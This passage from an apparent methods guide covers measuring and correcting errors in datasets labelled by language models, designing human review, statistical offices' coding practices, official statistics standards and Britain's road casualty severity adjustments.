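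The second variant keeps the probabilities behind the model's labels. A model may be 55% sure that one narrative describes a cyclist crash and 99% sure of another, but both get the label "yes". Wang and Li tested this variant in *Beyond Hard Labels* with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on three collections of text. Keeping the probabilities reduced the typical error in regression estimates by 3% to 21% with the basic correction, and by 0.6% to 4% with design-based supervised learning. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, because the human labels correct them too.

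A third method uses no human labels. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, address regressions where the model's measurement is the explanatory variable and random errors in it shrink the estimated effect. They split the source data into separate parts, measure the same thing from each, and use one measurement as an instrument for the other, so that the effect is estimated only from what the two have in common. They applied the method to a study of the German parliament, which had found that speeches with language more typical of women draw fewer reactions. For most kinds of reaction, the estimated effect grew by 50% to 100%.

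The method assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Ludwig and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, because one model's labels are correlated across prompts and different models are trained on much of the same text. If both measurements label an electric scooter as a bicycle, using one as an instrument for the other will not remove the mistake. Canen and Enamorado's formal argument also assumes that the model's average answer is the quantity of interest, so the method corrects random variation but not consistent misreading. Messing found that labels varied very little between repeated runs of one model, which suggests that consistent errors are the larger problem for many labelling tasks.

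### What a correction costs

Ignoring a model's labelling errors can make an analysis unreliable, even when most of the labels are correct. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90% of documents correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals from the regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their correction gave low bias and reliable intervals across 18 datasets. Ludwig and colleagues used 250 human labels to correct their regressions on 5,000 congressional bills. The corrected estimates always had a lower average squared error than estimates from the human labels alone.

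Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested 21 combinations of methods for choosing which records humans label, using those labels and selecting a model. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. With 100 human labels, a correction called confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to about 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it a lot. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply replacing labels.

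Much of that increase arises because small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose the ministry has 100,000 records from before the cycle lane opened and 100,000 from after, and people label 2,000 from each period. Even with the tuned correction, the estimated fall of 0.5 points has a margin of 0.7 points, so the interval runs from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 0.2. Baumann and colleagues would count this as a missed effect. The uncorrected estimate has a margin of only 0.2 points, but it wrongly shows a rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real fall, people would have to label nearly 9,000 records from each period.

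A more serious objection is that using the human labels alone often led to fewer wrong conclusions. With 1,000 human labels and no model, about 20% of conclusions were wrong, a lower average rate than with any of the corrections. Ludwig and colleagues found the opposite. One reason may be that their dataset had 20 bills for every human label, while Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task and let people label up to 70% of them. When people have read much of a collection, the model's labels for the rest add little. The two teams also measured different things, and an estimate can have a smaller error yet still fall on the wrong side of a significance cut-off.

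The table shows how much the typical error of the regression estimates in *Beyond Hard Labels* depends on the correction. Errors are in percentage points, and the ranges are across the three models.

| Method | Hate speech, 300 human labels | Protest events, 450 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 3.26–5.51 | 3.41–3.98 |
| Basic correction | 5.67–6.25 | 5.21–5.40 |
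| Design-based supervised learning | 4.81–4.86 | 4.26–4.40 |
| The same, using the model's probabilities | 4.66–4.81 | 4.09–4.30 |

In every case, the basic correction did worse than ignoring the model, as in the ministry's example, while design-based supervised learning did better. The uncorrected labels often gave the smallest error. With a few hundred human labels, a small bias can cause less error than the noise that a correction adds. But an analyst needs human labels to know that the bias is small.

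*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference for different numbers of expert labels. It finds a trade-off between bias and variance, and concludes that researchers still lack good ways to judge which method is more efficient in samples of realistic size.

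For a single count from a large dataset, the tuned correction is a sensible default, as it should do at least as well as the human labels alone unless the sample is very small. The ministry should also publish the estimate from the human labels alone. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the sampling or the weights are probably wrong. The ministry should choose its method before seeing the results, because trying several corrections and keeping the most convenient answer would reintroduce the bias that the corrections are meant to remove.

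### Pregnancies in five million crash narratives

A careful correction can be useful when cases are extremely rare, as a Texas study shows. No state crash database in the United States records pregnancy, but police officers sometimes mention it in their narratives. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 narratives from 2017 to 2025 for these mentions.

A keyword screen picked out 6,840 narratives. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, then classified 5,333 of them as describing a pregnant person involved in the crash. It confirmed 97.9% of the narratives with a specific term such as "pregnant" or "unborn", but only 2.1% of those with just an everyday phrase such as "expecting" or "with child". Most false matches described drivers who were expecting traffic to stop.

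To estimate how many cases the keywords had missed, the researchers ran the model on a random sample of 499,306 of the other narratives. It flagged 45. Reviewers could reach a decision on 42 of these and confirmed 14, which scales up to about 148 missed cases in the state.

People also read a sample of the narratives selected by keyword, without seeing the model's probabilities. The sample included extra narratives that the model had classified with low confidence, so the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. Sensitivity was 99.9% and specificity was 100%.

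They applied the Rogan–Gladen formula only to the 6,840 narratives from the keyword screen, about 78% of which were true cases. In the full collection, roughly one narrative in a thousand mentions a pregnancy. At 99.9% specificity, there would be about 5,000 false alarms in that collection, nearly as many as the real cases. People would have to read tens of thousands of narratives to measure specificity precisely enough for the formula to work.

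After adding the missed cases, Rafe and Das estimated that 5,467 crashes had a documented pregnancy, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The estimate is slightly less than 5,481, the sum of 5,333 and 148, probably because their simulation allowed for some false alarms even though the readers had found none.

Two parts of the estimate depend on very few readings. The 100% specificity comes from only 27 narratives without a pregnancy, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. In a separate check, people confirmed all 299 of the model's positive cases that they could settle, which is reassuring. The estimated number of missed cases depends on the 14 confirmed out of 42, and the uncertainty in that proportion alone gives a range of roughly 90 to 220. Neither uncertainty would change the total by more than a few per cent.

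The total is still a small fraction of the pregnant people in Texas crashes. Using birth statistics and the number of women drivers in crashes, Rafe and Das calculated that about 129,000 pregnant drivers should have been involved over the nine years. The narratives document about 3,600, or under 3%. The calculation assumes that pregnant women are as likely to crash as other women of the same age, which may be wrong. But even if they were half as likely, the narratives would cover less than 6%.

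The documented cases also aren't typical. Police recorded 73% of the documented pregnant drivers as injured, compared with 20% of the women drivers used for comparison. The data can't show whether pregnancy is linked to more or less serious crashes, although someone who took the narratives at face value would conclude that pregnant women have much worse ones. When the researchers tried different assumptions about how often officers mention pregnancy in serious and minor crashes, the odds ratio for a serious or fatal crash ranged from 0.03 to 88. The rate of documented pregnancies also fell by about 2.6% a year, which could reflect a change in either crashes or officers' habits.

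The correction changed the count of written mentions by 2.5% and made it accurate. It could not add the 97% of cases that officers never wrote down, because a validation sample of narratives has no information about them. Finding those pregnancies requires another source, such as birth records linked to crash reports, or a box for pregnancy on the crash form. The ministry's corrected count of 2,000 cyclist crashes has the same limit, since it leaves out every crash that was not reported to the police.

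## Deciding what people review and how

"Human review" can mean labeling a sample to measure the model's errors, reading individual records and fixing them, or deciding whether to release the finished dataset, and the ministry needs all three.

Suppose people label a random 1,000 of the ministry's 100,000 crash records. They would find about 31 wrong labels, which is enough to estimate the error rate. But correcting those 31 would leave about 3,100 mistakes in the records that nobody read.

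If people instead read all 4,740 flagged crashes, they can remove the 2,940 false cases and keep the 1,800 real ones. They won't find the 200 real cases the model failed to flag, so the count goes from more than twice the true number to 10% too low. Comparisons between districts can also stay wrong, because reviewing flagged crashes doesn't recover missed cases, and the model may have missed more of them in some districts than in others.

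Whoever approves a release has to check totals as well as records, because a person checking flags one at a time would have no reason to suspect a false trend like the one caused by the new model version. Errors can also cancel out in a total, so the approver also needs an error rate measured on a random sample of the finished records. The sample has to be taken after people have made their corrections, because an error rate measured earlier wouldn't describe the released dataset.

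### Choosing which records to fix

The table shows what several choices would achieve for the ministry if reviewers never made mistakes.

| What people read | Records read | Wrong labels left | Final count (true number 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3,140 | 4,740 |
| A random sample | 1,000 | 3,109 | 4,713 |
| All flagged records | 4,740 | 200 | 1,800 |
| All flagged records and the 2,000 likeliest misses | 6,740 | 40 | 1,960 |
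| Disagreements between two models with unrelated mistakes | 6,064 | 108 | 2,068 |
| Disagreements between two models that share most mistakes | 1,980 | 2,150 | 3,850 |

Among the unflagged records, those that the ministry singled out for its validation sample are the most likely to have been missed. Reading them as well as the flagged records gives the most accurate list here, but takes the most work.

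To save time, the ministry could read only the records on which the model has low confidence. This works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. But if officers often write "bike" for a motorcycle, the model may confidently label every such crash as a cyclist crash, and reviewers would see none of those records.

People should also check records that have a large influence on a result, such as the largest values in a table or the few fatal crashes in a before-and-after comparison. One wrong label changes the ministry's count by one, but a model that records a running total as one day's new cases can add thousands of cases to a table.

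The rule for choosing which records people review has to be the same for welcome and unwelcome results. Suppose two districts each have 100 flagged crashes, 38 of them real. If officials check only the district where a safety campaign seems to have failed, its count will drop to 38 while the other stays at 100, and the campaign will look like a success.

### When two models agree

Disagreement between models helps identify records that need checking, but agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Both models in the table have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 94% of the records, and only 108 of the agreed labels are wrong.

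Now suppose both models miss the same 150 cyclist crashes and wrongly flag the same 2,000 other records. They agree on 98% of the records, which looks better, and people have only 1,980 disagreements to read. But the final count is almost twice the true number, because nobody reads the 2,150 records that both models got wrong.

Language models seem to resemble each other more than they resemble people, at least on some tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared how GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and paid online workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. The labels were 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Comparing Llama's labels with GPT-4's gave an F1 score of 0.62. Against the majority view of five workers, GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44.

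The workers often disagreed with each other, which lowers any model's score against them, so the gap doesn't prove the models were wrong. But an analyst who treated the models' agreement as confirmation could have interpreted the themes differently from most of the workers.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, with 410 participants, tested whether seeing a model's answer shifts people's own answers towards it. Some workers labelled the excerpts without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, a list marked as coming from AI, or choices already highlighted on the screen.

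Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels it had given. When they saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format. Showing workers the suggestions as a list raised GPT-4's F1 score against their labels from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's answers were the same.

Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions. The two models agreed with each other much less than that, so the workers must have been partly following whichever model's suggestions they saw. A team that validated either model this way would have concluded that the model it chose was fairly accurate.

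GPT-4's suggestions also changed what an analyst would learn about vaccination. Without them, workers found only four excerpts in which someone based the decision on data, the fewest for any of the three personal motives. With them, workers found 19, which tied for second. A health department could have responded to the higher count by publishing more statistics, even though most people had other reasons.

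The workers didn't save time either. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Some of the drift may have been improvement, because people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what sentences reveal about the speaker, human annotators missed the clue in "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") that the speaker might be vegetarian, but a model caught it. The themes in the New York conversations were also open to interpretation, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the changed labels were mistakes.

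In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task with clearer answers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures from tables of company greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a value described as extracted by an AI, but the researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors of the kinds that language models had made in earlier work.

Workers caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the written definitions to recognise. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules. Everyone saw a suggested value, so the experiment measures how often reviewers miss errors, but not how much the suggestion contributed to those misses.

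The ministry's difficult cases, such as electric scooters and parked bicycles, are also questions of definition. If reviewers read every flagged record and caught 31% of the 2,940 false cases, more than 2,000 would remain, and the count would still be almost twice the true number.

Anchored labels would also spoil the statistical correction in the previous section, which depends on the average difference between human and model labels. Suppose the readers of the validation sample saw the model's answers and caught only 77% of its mistakes. The measured difference would be −2.1 percentage points instead of −2.74, and the corrected share would be 2.6% instead of 2.0%. The ministry would overstate the number of cyclist crashes by about 600 and report a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

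Both experiments used paid online workers, and trained staff may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on a computer's advice and four in which they didn't. All four had experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and their over-reliance was much weaker. This is encouraging for planning officers or experienced crash analysts, but the studies differed in other ways, so an agency should test its own reviewers.

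### Keeping reviewers independent

The most reliable precaution is to hide the model's answer from reviewers, as for the validation sample. This makes fixing records slower, but the model's answer can still be useful if reviewers see it after making their own judgement. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators worked in this order, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements.

If that is too slow for every record, the ministry can hide the model's answer for a random subset and compare the results. About 62% of the flagged crashes are false cases, so careful readers who don't know which records the model flagged should reject about 62% of the flagged ones. If the regular reviewers reject only 45%, they are accepting more than a quarter of the false cases.

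Planted errors measure the same thing more directly. The ministry could insert 100 records with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and remove them before publication. If reviewers caught 77 of the planted mistakes and rejected 2,264 other records, they probably missed about 680 more false cases. This assumes that they rejected no real cyclist crashes and that the planted mistakes were as hard to spot as the model's own. Typing errors would be too easy, so some of the planted mistakes should depend on the definitions. The ministry should also insert some correct but surprising values, to identify reviewers who reject too much.

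Time per record is a weaker signal of careful review. Beck and colleagues' workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether their answer was right or wrong. Workers who spent more time on the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct values. A reviewer who spends two seconds on each police narrative isn't reading it, but spending a minute on each doesn't prove that they are reading well. Time matters more for planning the work. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a computer's first suggestion when they had less time to decide, so a daily quota that forces reviewers to hurry is likely to let more errors through.

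Reviewers also need to be able to reject an answer easily. In half of the groups in Beck and colleagues' experiment, anyone who rejected a value had to type in the right one. These workers missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). A form could even out the effort by asking reviewers to mark the supporting passage whether they accept or reject a value, but the experiment didn't test this. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical about AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to the team that built the system.

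The person who approves a release needs the same freedom. If nobody can postpone publication, that person can only describe the problems. The ministry should agree beforehand on the conditions that would stop a release, such as a sensitivity below a set level in any district, and give someone outside the project the authority to enforce them.

### How statistical offices code jobs, industries and products

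Statistical offices have long turned people's own words into standard codes, for example by coding a survey respondent who writes "sparky" as an electrician. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes three ways to organise this work that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) set out in 2021. A program can assign all the codes, assign only those above a confidence threshold and leave the rest to clerks, or suggest codes for people to choose from.

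The clerks' own codes are an uncertain standard. In the studies of occupation coding that *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites, agreement between human coders ranged from 42% to 71%. In *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding*, agreement was 95.1%. A program that matches a clerk's codes 80% of the time may be as good as a second clerk in one office and much worse in another. A program may more easily outperform people who code in the field. In Zambia's labour force survey, interviewers assign the codes, and Rossow (2025) reports that a language model coded substantially better than they did.

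With a confidence threshold, the share of cases a program codes and the accuracy of those codes can vary widely between groups. In *Two Applications of Machine Learning at Statistics Sweden*, Kasche describes an older program that coded almost 70% of occupations with almost 90% accuracy. It coded 80% of jobs that need little education, with over 90% accuracy, but only 30% of managers' jobs, with about 70% accuracy.

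The program would code about 9 out of 100 managers wrongly and leave 70 for the clerks. Out of 100 people in jobs that need little education, it would code fewer than 8 wrongly and leave 20. If the clerks coded the rest correctly, both groups would have similar error rates. But if the office dropped the uncoded records to save money, its statistics would leave out most of the managers.

The European project AIML4OS, in which statistical offices develop AI tools together, has published results for a system that combines text matching with a neural network. The system codes the clearest answers automatically and suggests codes for the others. For text matching, the team set the threshold for automatic coding at 0.91, which keeps the error rate below 3% to 4%, about the same as for manual coding. The table shows the results.

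| What the text describes | Coded automatically | Correct code among the top 5 | Correct code among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 38% | 93% | 96% |
| Household spending | 33% | 90% | 95% |
| Education | 15% | 82% | 87% |
| Industry | 13% | 72% | 78% |

The correct industry code is missing from the first five suggestions 28% of the time. A clerk who picks the most plausible suggestion in those cases would be wrong, so the screen needs a "none of these" option that is as easy to choose as the others.

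### What the offices' language model trials found

The offices have published much less about how accurately large language models do this work. At Statistics Netherlands, a small group of experienced data scientists tried models on job advertisements, company accounts and descriptions of businesses. *How to cope with innovation and the pace of change* (Ponsen, Puts and Toepoel, 2025) gives no accuracy figures for these trials and reports that nothing had gone into production. The office restricted the trials because errors could directly affect its statistics. It used only models that it could run on its own computers, and newer models quickly overtook these. The best open model in December 2023 had dropped 90 places by June 2024 in the ranking the team used.

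Statistics Sweden leads the part of AIML4OS that deals with language models. Participants at a two-day event in Lisbon in June 2025 built three prototypes, which Engdahl (2026) describes in *WP12 LLM prototype A*. One extracts figures such as revenue, staff numbers and carbon emissions from company reports, a task much like building the datasets discussed here. The team tried it on a handful of reports and did not measure its accuracy. Engdahl says none of the three is ready for production.

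The ONS Data Science Campus reports that in an early ONS trial on industry codes, a language model agreed with clerks only marginally more often than the older method of logistic regression did. Current models are much stronger, so this result is a poor guide to what a new trial would find.

Survey Assist, a later tool from the Office for National Statistics, uses a language model to get better information from respondents before anyone assigns a code. If a respondent writes "school", the model can generate a follow-up question about what kind, which a clerk could not work out from that answer later. According to the *Survey Assist* record, the tool then assigns an industry code, and the office plans to add occupation codes. The tool was still in development in October 2025 and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The record gives no accuracy figure.

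Clerks check the tool's codes during testing, but the ONS expects the full survey to be too large for this. Instead, the tool will regularly recode a fixed set of answers that clerks have already coded, and analysts will look for industries that seem too common or too rare before publication. People will therefore measure errors and approve the release, but not fix individual records. That is reasonable for national totals, and the online survey already codes answers automatically. But a fixed test set mainly reveals changes in the model. If respondents start describing new kinds of work, the ONS will need clerks to code some of those answers to find out whether the tool codes them correctly.

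Some recoding jobs are too large to do by hand. France's statistical office, INSEE, has a program trained on 2.7 million business records coded under the old European classification of industries. For 52% of these records, the old code corresponds to several codes in the new classification. SSPHub's *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) describes a project in which a language model chooses among the new codes for about 1.4 million records. The program will then learn from the model's choices, including any mistakes. People can't check every choice, but they could code a random sample of the records without seeing what the model chose.

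Australia's occupation coder, which went live in October 2025, uses an older kind of machine learning rather than a language model. It was trained on census answers, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics is also exploring a small language model called DistilBERT (*WoAG Occupation Coding Service User Guide*, 2025). When the coder's confidence is below a threshold, it returns up to three suggestions instead of a code. Bureau staff told iTnews that it can code about 95% of records, leaving about 5% for people (*ABS "extensively" tests AWS-based occupation autocoder for June launch*, 2025). The 95% is the share of records that get a code, whether or not the code is right.

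The bureau has also used ChatGPT to draft lists of the tasks in each occupation. Precision and sensitivity were both about 69%, which would be far too low for an automatic coder whose output nobody reviews. Analysts reviewed these drafts, however, and FST Media reports that the project saved about 1,600 hours.

The user guide also gives examples of mistakes that a confidence threshold may not catch. The coder treats every entry as a job, so it codes "prisoner" as a correctional officer and "student" as a student services adviser. For "retired boilermaker", it may return "retired", "boilermaker" or something else, and the guide warns that such records may need review. A simple search for words like "retired" and "student" would send these records to a clerk even when the coder's confidence score is high.

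## How the standards for official statistics compare

The statistical offices in the previous section work under published codes that set out how to choose sources, measure errors, announce changes and protect the people in their records. Most people who build datasets with language models don't have to follow these codes, but they can still use them as a checklist. Official figures sometimes fall short of the codes too.

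### The main standards and whom they bind

The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics apply most widely. The UN Statistical Commission adopted them in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. They include impartiality, confidentiality, scientific methods and openness about sources. *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, from the UN Statistics Division, presents them as the global foundation for these values, but they aren't legally binding. The UN also published a quality assurance framework in 2019, which national offices can adapt when they write their own rules.

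The European Statistics Code of Practice applies to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and to national statistical authorities. Its principles include professional independence, sound methods and accuracy. *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* (Dumpert, 2025) describes the European quality frameworks as the authorities' self-imposed commitments, which rank below the law. In the United States, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology published a data quality framework in 2020 as guidance for federal agencies. The framework groups eleven aspects of quality under utility, objectivity and integrity.

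Britain's rules have more legal force. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) contains ten standards that producers of official statistics must meet, and the regulator can remove a statistic's accreditation if they don't. If a British department used a language model to count cyclist crashes and published the count as an official statistic, all ten standards would apply, just as they would if a person had read the police narratives. If the department published the count as research instead, only three shorter standards would apply, on access, clear explanation and impartial advice. Universities and companies don't have to follow either set, but they can join the regulator's voluntary scheme.

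Two other standards, both from work at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), deal with algorithms. The Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms (Yung, Tam and colleagues, 2022), reprinted in the UNECE book *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), covers accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness. UNECE's framework on responsible AI covers fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, according to a summary in The Living Library. Both are guidance, but Dumpert reports that German official statistics made a version of the first framework binding, with robustness added to its five dimensions.

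### Where model-built datasets fall short

The table compares the main requirements with common practice. The second column draws mostly on the British code. The third generalises from projects such as Groundsource and from the survey of journal papers by Desai and colleagues, though some projects do much better than it describes.

| Requirement | What the standards require | What model-built datasets usually provide | What would close the gap |
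|---|---|---|---|
| Defined concepts | Recognised definitions, with reasons for any departure | A word or short phrase in a prompt | Written rules, published with the data |
| Known source coverage | Suitable sources, monitored for bias and change | At best, a list of sources | Comparison with an independent list of events |
| Measured error | Estimates of error and bias, where possible | One accuracy score, often for records that passed a filter | A validation sample from the whole collection and a margin of error for each total |
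| Reproducibility | Results that another person can repeat | The model's name and sometimes the prompt | Saved inputs, outputs, settings and model version |
| Documented methods | A prominent account of methods and their weaknesses | A paper, sometimes about an earlier version | A description updated with every release |
| Comparability over time | Notice of changes and a consistent back series, where possible | A longer series with no adjustment for changing sources | Old and new methods run on the same records |
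| Revisions | A published policy and a clear account of each change | A new file | Numbered releases with a list of changes |
| Independence | A chief statistician who approves methods and release dates | Builders who test and release their own product | Outside approval and a release date fixed in advance |
| Confidentiality | Secure handling, and checks that no one can be identified | Anything from models on an office's own computers to uploads to chat websites | A review of where the text goes and what the finished table reveals |

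The gap in definitions is the easiest to close. British road casualty statistics count a collision only if it happened on a public highway and injured someone. A model that flags every narrative mentioning a bicycle would also count unhurt cyclists and falls in private car parks. A department may have good reasons to include these cases, but under the code it would have to explain why its total differs from the usual one.

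Source coverage is the hardest problem to solve, because in many countries nobody has collected an independent list to compare the dataset with. The British code doesn't solve it, since it requires producers only to monitor their sources and explain the limitations.

Yung and colleagues distinguish accuracy for individual records, for the distribution of a variable, and for the final estimate. The ministry's cyclist model did well on individual records and badly on the final estimate. A published accuracy score normally describes only the individual records. An official statistician also has to estimate the uncertainty of the total, but the British code requires this only "where possible", so even an official release may give no margin of error.

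### Repeating and explaining a result

Yung and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of reproducibility. The most basic is that someone can repeat the same procedure on the same data and get the same result. If an office cannot share the data because they are confidential, Yung and colleagues suggest that a colleague who did not do the original work should repeat it inside the office.

Results are harder to reproduce when a company runs the language model and can change or withdraw it. If the ministry has saved the model's answer for every record, a colleague can still repeat the later steps, such as merging reports and calculating totals, but nobody can repeat the extraction once the model is gone. A model that the ministry can download and keep avoids this problem, though it may be less accurate.

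A stricter test is to try a few other reasonable methods, as Yung and colleagues recommend, and see whether they lead to essentially the same conclusion. Many projects that use language models would probably fail this test, because Baumann and colleagues found that changing the model or prompt often changed the conclusion.

Yung and colleagues use "explainability" to mean that a person can understand how the input affects the output. They give the example of a system that seemed to predict pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise the type of X-ray machine. Doctors used portable machines for patients in critical condition, so the system could make correct predictions based on the machine instead of signs of the disease.

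One check they describe is to change a detail and see whether the answer changes. For example, a program that codes occupations might classify someone who cut a finger while "chopping" on a wooden board as a cook, but as a sculptor if "chopping" is changed to "carving". The ministry could also replace "bicycle" with "motorcycle" in some narratives. If the model still flagged them as cyclist crashes, it would be relying on something else, such as the name of a cycle route.

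Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI and official statistics* that the output of generative AI is difficult to trace back to its inputs. This is true of the model's internal workings, but for a table of crashes or floods, a quoted passage supporting each value is probably more useful than an account of how the model reached it.

An office should first decide how accurate a model has to be, then compare the costs of the models that are accurate enough. In their framework, Yung and colleagues suggest measuring cost effectiveness as accuracy per unit of cost, using the F1 score for example. Taken literally, this would favour a model with an F1 of 50% that costs £100 over one with an F1 of 95% that costs £1,000.

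### Independence and confidentiality

The British code separates the people who produce statistics from those who might benefit from them. A chief statistician or head of profession approves the methods and timing, and producers announce release dates in advance and keep ministers' comments out of the release. These rules make it harder to delay an embarrassing figure or choose the method that gives the most favourable result.

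The people who build a dataset with a language model often also choose the method, test it and decide when to publish. That doesn't make their results wrong, and the British government's AI team published some unflattering results for its own tool, Extract. But an analyst who can try several prompts after seeing the totals has the kind of freedom that these rules restrict. Another risk, mentioned by Choi and colleagues, is that an office can't easily leave its supplier, or that its production stops when the technology changes.

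Confidentiality matters both when the text goes into the model and when the finished table is published. Bharati and colleagues uploaded narratives of fatal crashes to ordinary chat websites. Before doing this with confidential narratives, a British statistics producer would have to make sure that it was secure and lawful. The finished table can also identify people. If a district had one crash involving a pregnant cyclist, a neighbour could work out who she was and learn from the other columns whether she had been drinking. Statistical offices often combine or hide such small counts before publishing.

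Dumpert notes that German law goes further. Statistical offices there must delete names and addresses as early as possible, and nobody may try to work out whom a record describes. Although a dataset built from newspapers starts with public text, combining scattered reports about one person in a single row can reveal more than any one article did.

### How Britain adjusted for a change in recording

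British road casualty statistics show how an office can handle a change in how it measures something. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* explains that police officers used to decide whether an injury was serious or slight. Many forces now use systems in which officers choose the injuries from a list and the computer assigns the severity, such as serious for a broken arm and slight for whiplash.

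The new systems should be more accurate, but early analysis suggested that switching to them had added between 5% and 15% to Britain's total of recorded serious injuries. Forces switched at different times, starting with Surrey in 2012, and 33 had done so by the end of 2024. After the switch, recorded serious injuries rose sharply in London but stayed fairly stable in Durham, where staff had already been checking severity carefully. An analyst who compared the two forces could have concluded that London's roads had become much more dangerous.

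The Office for National Statistics developed a correction, which the Department for Transport's *Annex* describes. It has three main steps:

1. A regression estimates the probability that a casualty would count as serious, given details such as the type of road user, the weather, the police force and the recording system. Each force has its own trend over time and its own effect from switching.
2. For forces that haven't switched, the model assumes that the effect would be the same as in the median force.
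3. Every casualty since 2004 gets a probability of being serious under the new kind of system, and the probabilities add up to the adjusted total. A hundred casualties with a probability of 20% each would add 20 serious injuries.

The department publishes these probabilities, so a researcher can, for example, calculate adjusted figures for cyclists in one county. It also explains that a comparison needs the adjusted figures if it mixes old and new recording systems, either because a force switched during the period or because only some of the forces had switched.

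The adjusted figures depend on the model, and the department says it is less sure about totals than about trends. The assumption about the median force is one reason. When forces that joined in 2019 supplied another year of data, their adjusted figures changed by 2% to 8%, although the national trend hardly moved. In 2024, data from Northamptonshire's new system had such a large, unexplained effect on the model that the department treated the force as if it hadn't switched.

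A change of method can also alter trends. When the department replaced an earlier adjustment method with the regression, the adjusted number of serious injuries was 9% higher for 2013 but only 1% higher for 2018. A series that had been flat between those years would show a fall of about 7% under the new method.

New data also change the figures for earlier years. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025) gave 29,467 people killed or seriously injured in 2024. The department's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, provisional results* (2026) gave 29,910 for 2025 and described this as a rise of 4%. The department had by then revised the 2024 figure downwards. *Numbers killed or seriously injured in crashes in Britain on the rise* (2026), from the road safety charity Brake, gives the revised number of serious injuries in 2024 as 27,262,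 down from 27,865, which makes the rise in the total 3.6%. Anyone who copies each year's number from that year's report will wrongly calculate a rise of only 1.5%.

Revisions can affect whether an agency appears to be meeting its targets. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, had a target of halving deaths and serious injuries from their average in 2005–09. According to Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety*, the adjustment lowered that average from 3,100 to 2,999. In 2025, 1,875 people were killed or seriously injured, which is 37.5% below the adjusted average and 39.5% below the original. The agency missed its target either way, but the adjustment could have decided the result in a closer case.

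A ministry that changes its language model is in an easier position than the department was, because it can run both versions on the same narratives, whereas officers can't go back to a crash from 2010 and record the injuries again. The British adjustment makes the years comparable by estimating what the new systems would have recorded, but it doesn't correct any injuries that those systems misclassify.

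### Official figures have errors too

An accredited statistic can be incomplete. The regulator has accredited the department's annual report for 2024, but the report says that the police never learn of a considerable proportion of non-fatal casualties. Very few deaths, if any, go unreported. Recorded slight injuries fell by 38% between 2014 and 2024, while deaths fell by 10%. The department doesn't know whether the fall in the overall casualty rate reflects fewer injuries or less reporting. It also warns that some police forces misrecorded collisions or failed to record them in earlier years.

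Changing categories also causes problems. British police used to record "contributory factors" for each crash and are now moving to a new list of "road safety factors". By 2024, officers had used the new list directly for about a quarter of collisions. Their answers differed noticeably from those the department had converted from the old list, so it left these collisions out of its analysis of factors. That kept the series consistent but excluded some police forces.

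Official statistics can also fall short on independence. In a 2024 letter to the department, *Statistics on reported road casualties in Great Britain*, Pont noted that the list of people who could see the figures before publication had grown, although the regulator had already raised the issue in 2019.

A model-built dataset can fail most of the requirements in the table and be closer to the truth than an official figure. In Bangladesh, some news-based counts of road deaths are much closer than the official count to the estimates from death records. The main advantage of a good official release is that it describes its known faults and someone has a duty to correct them.

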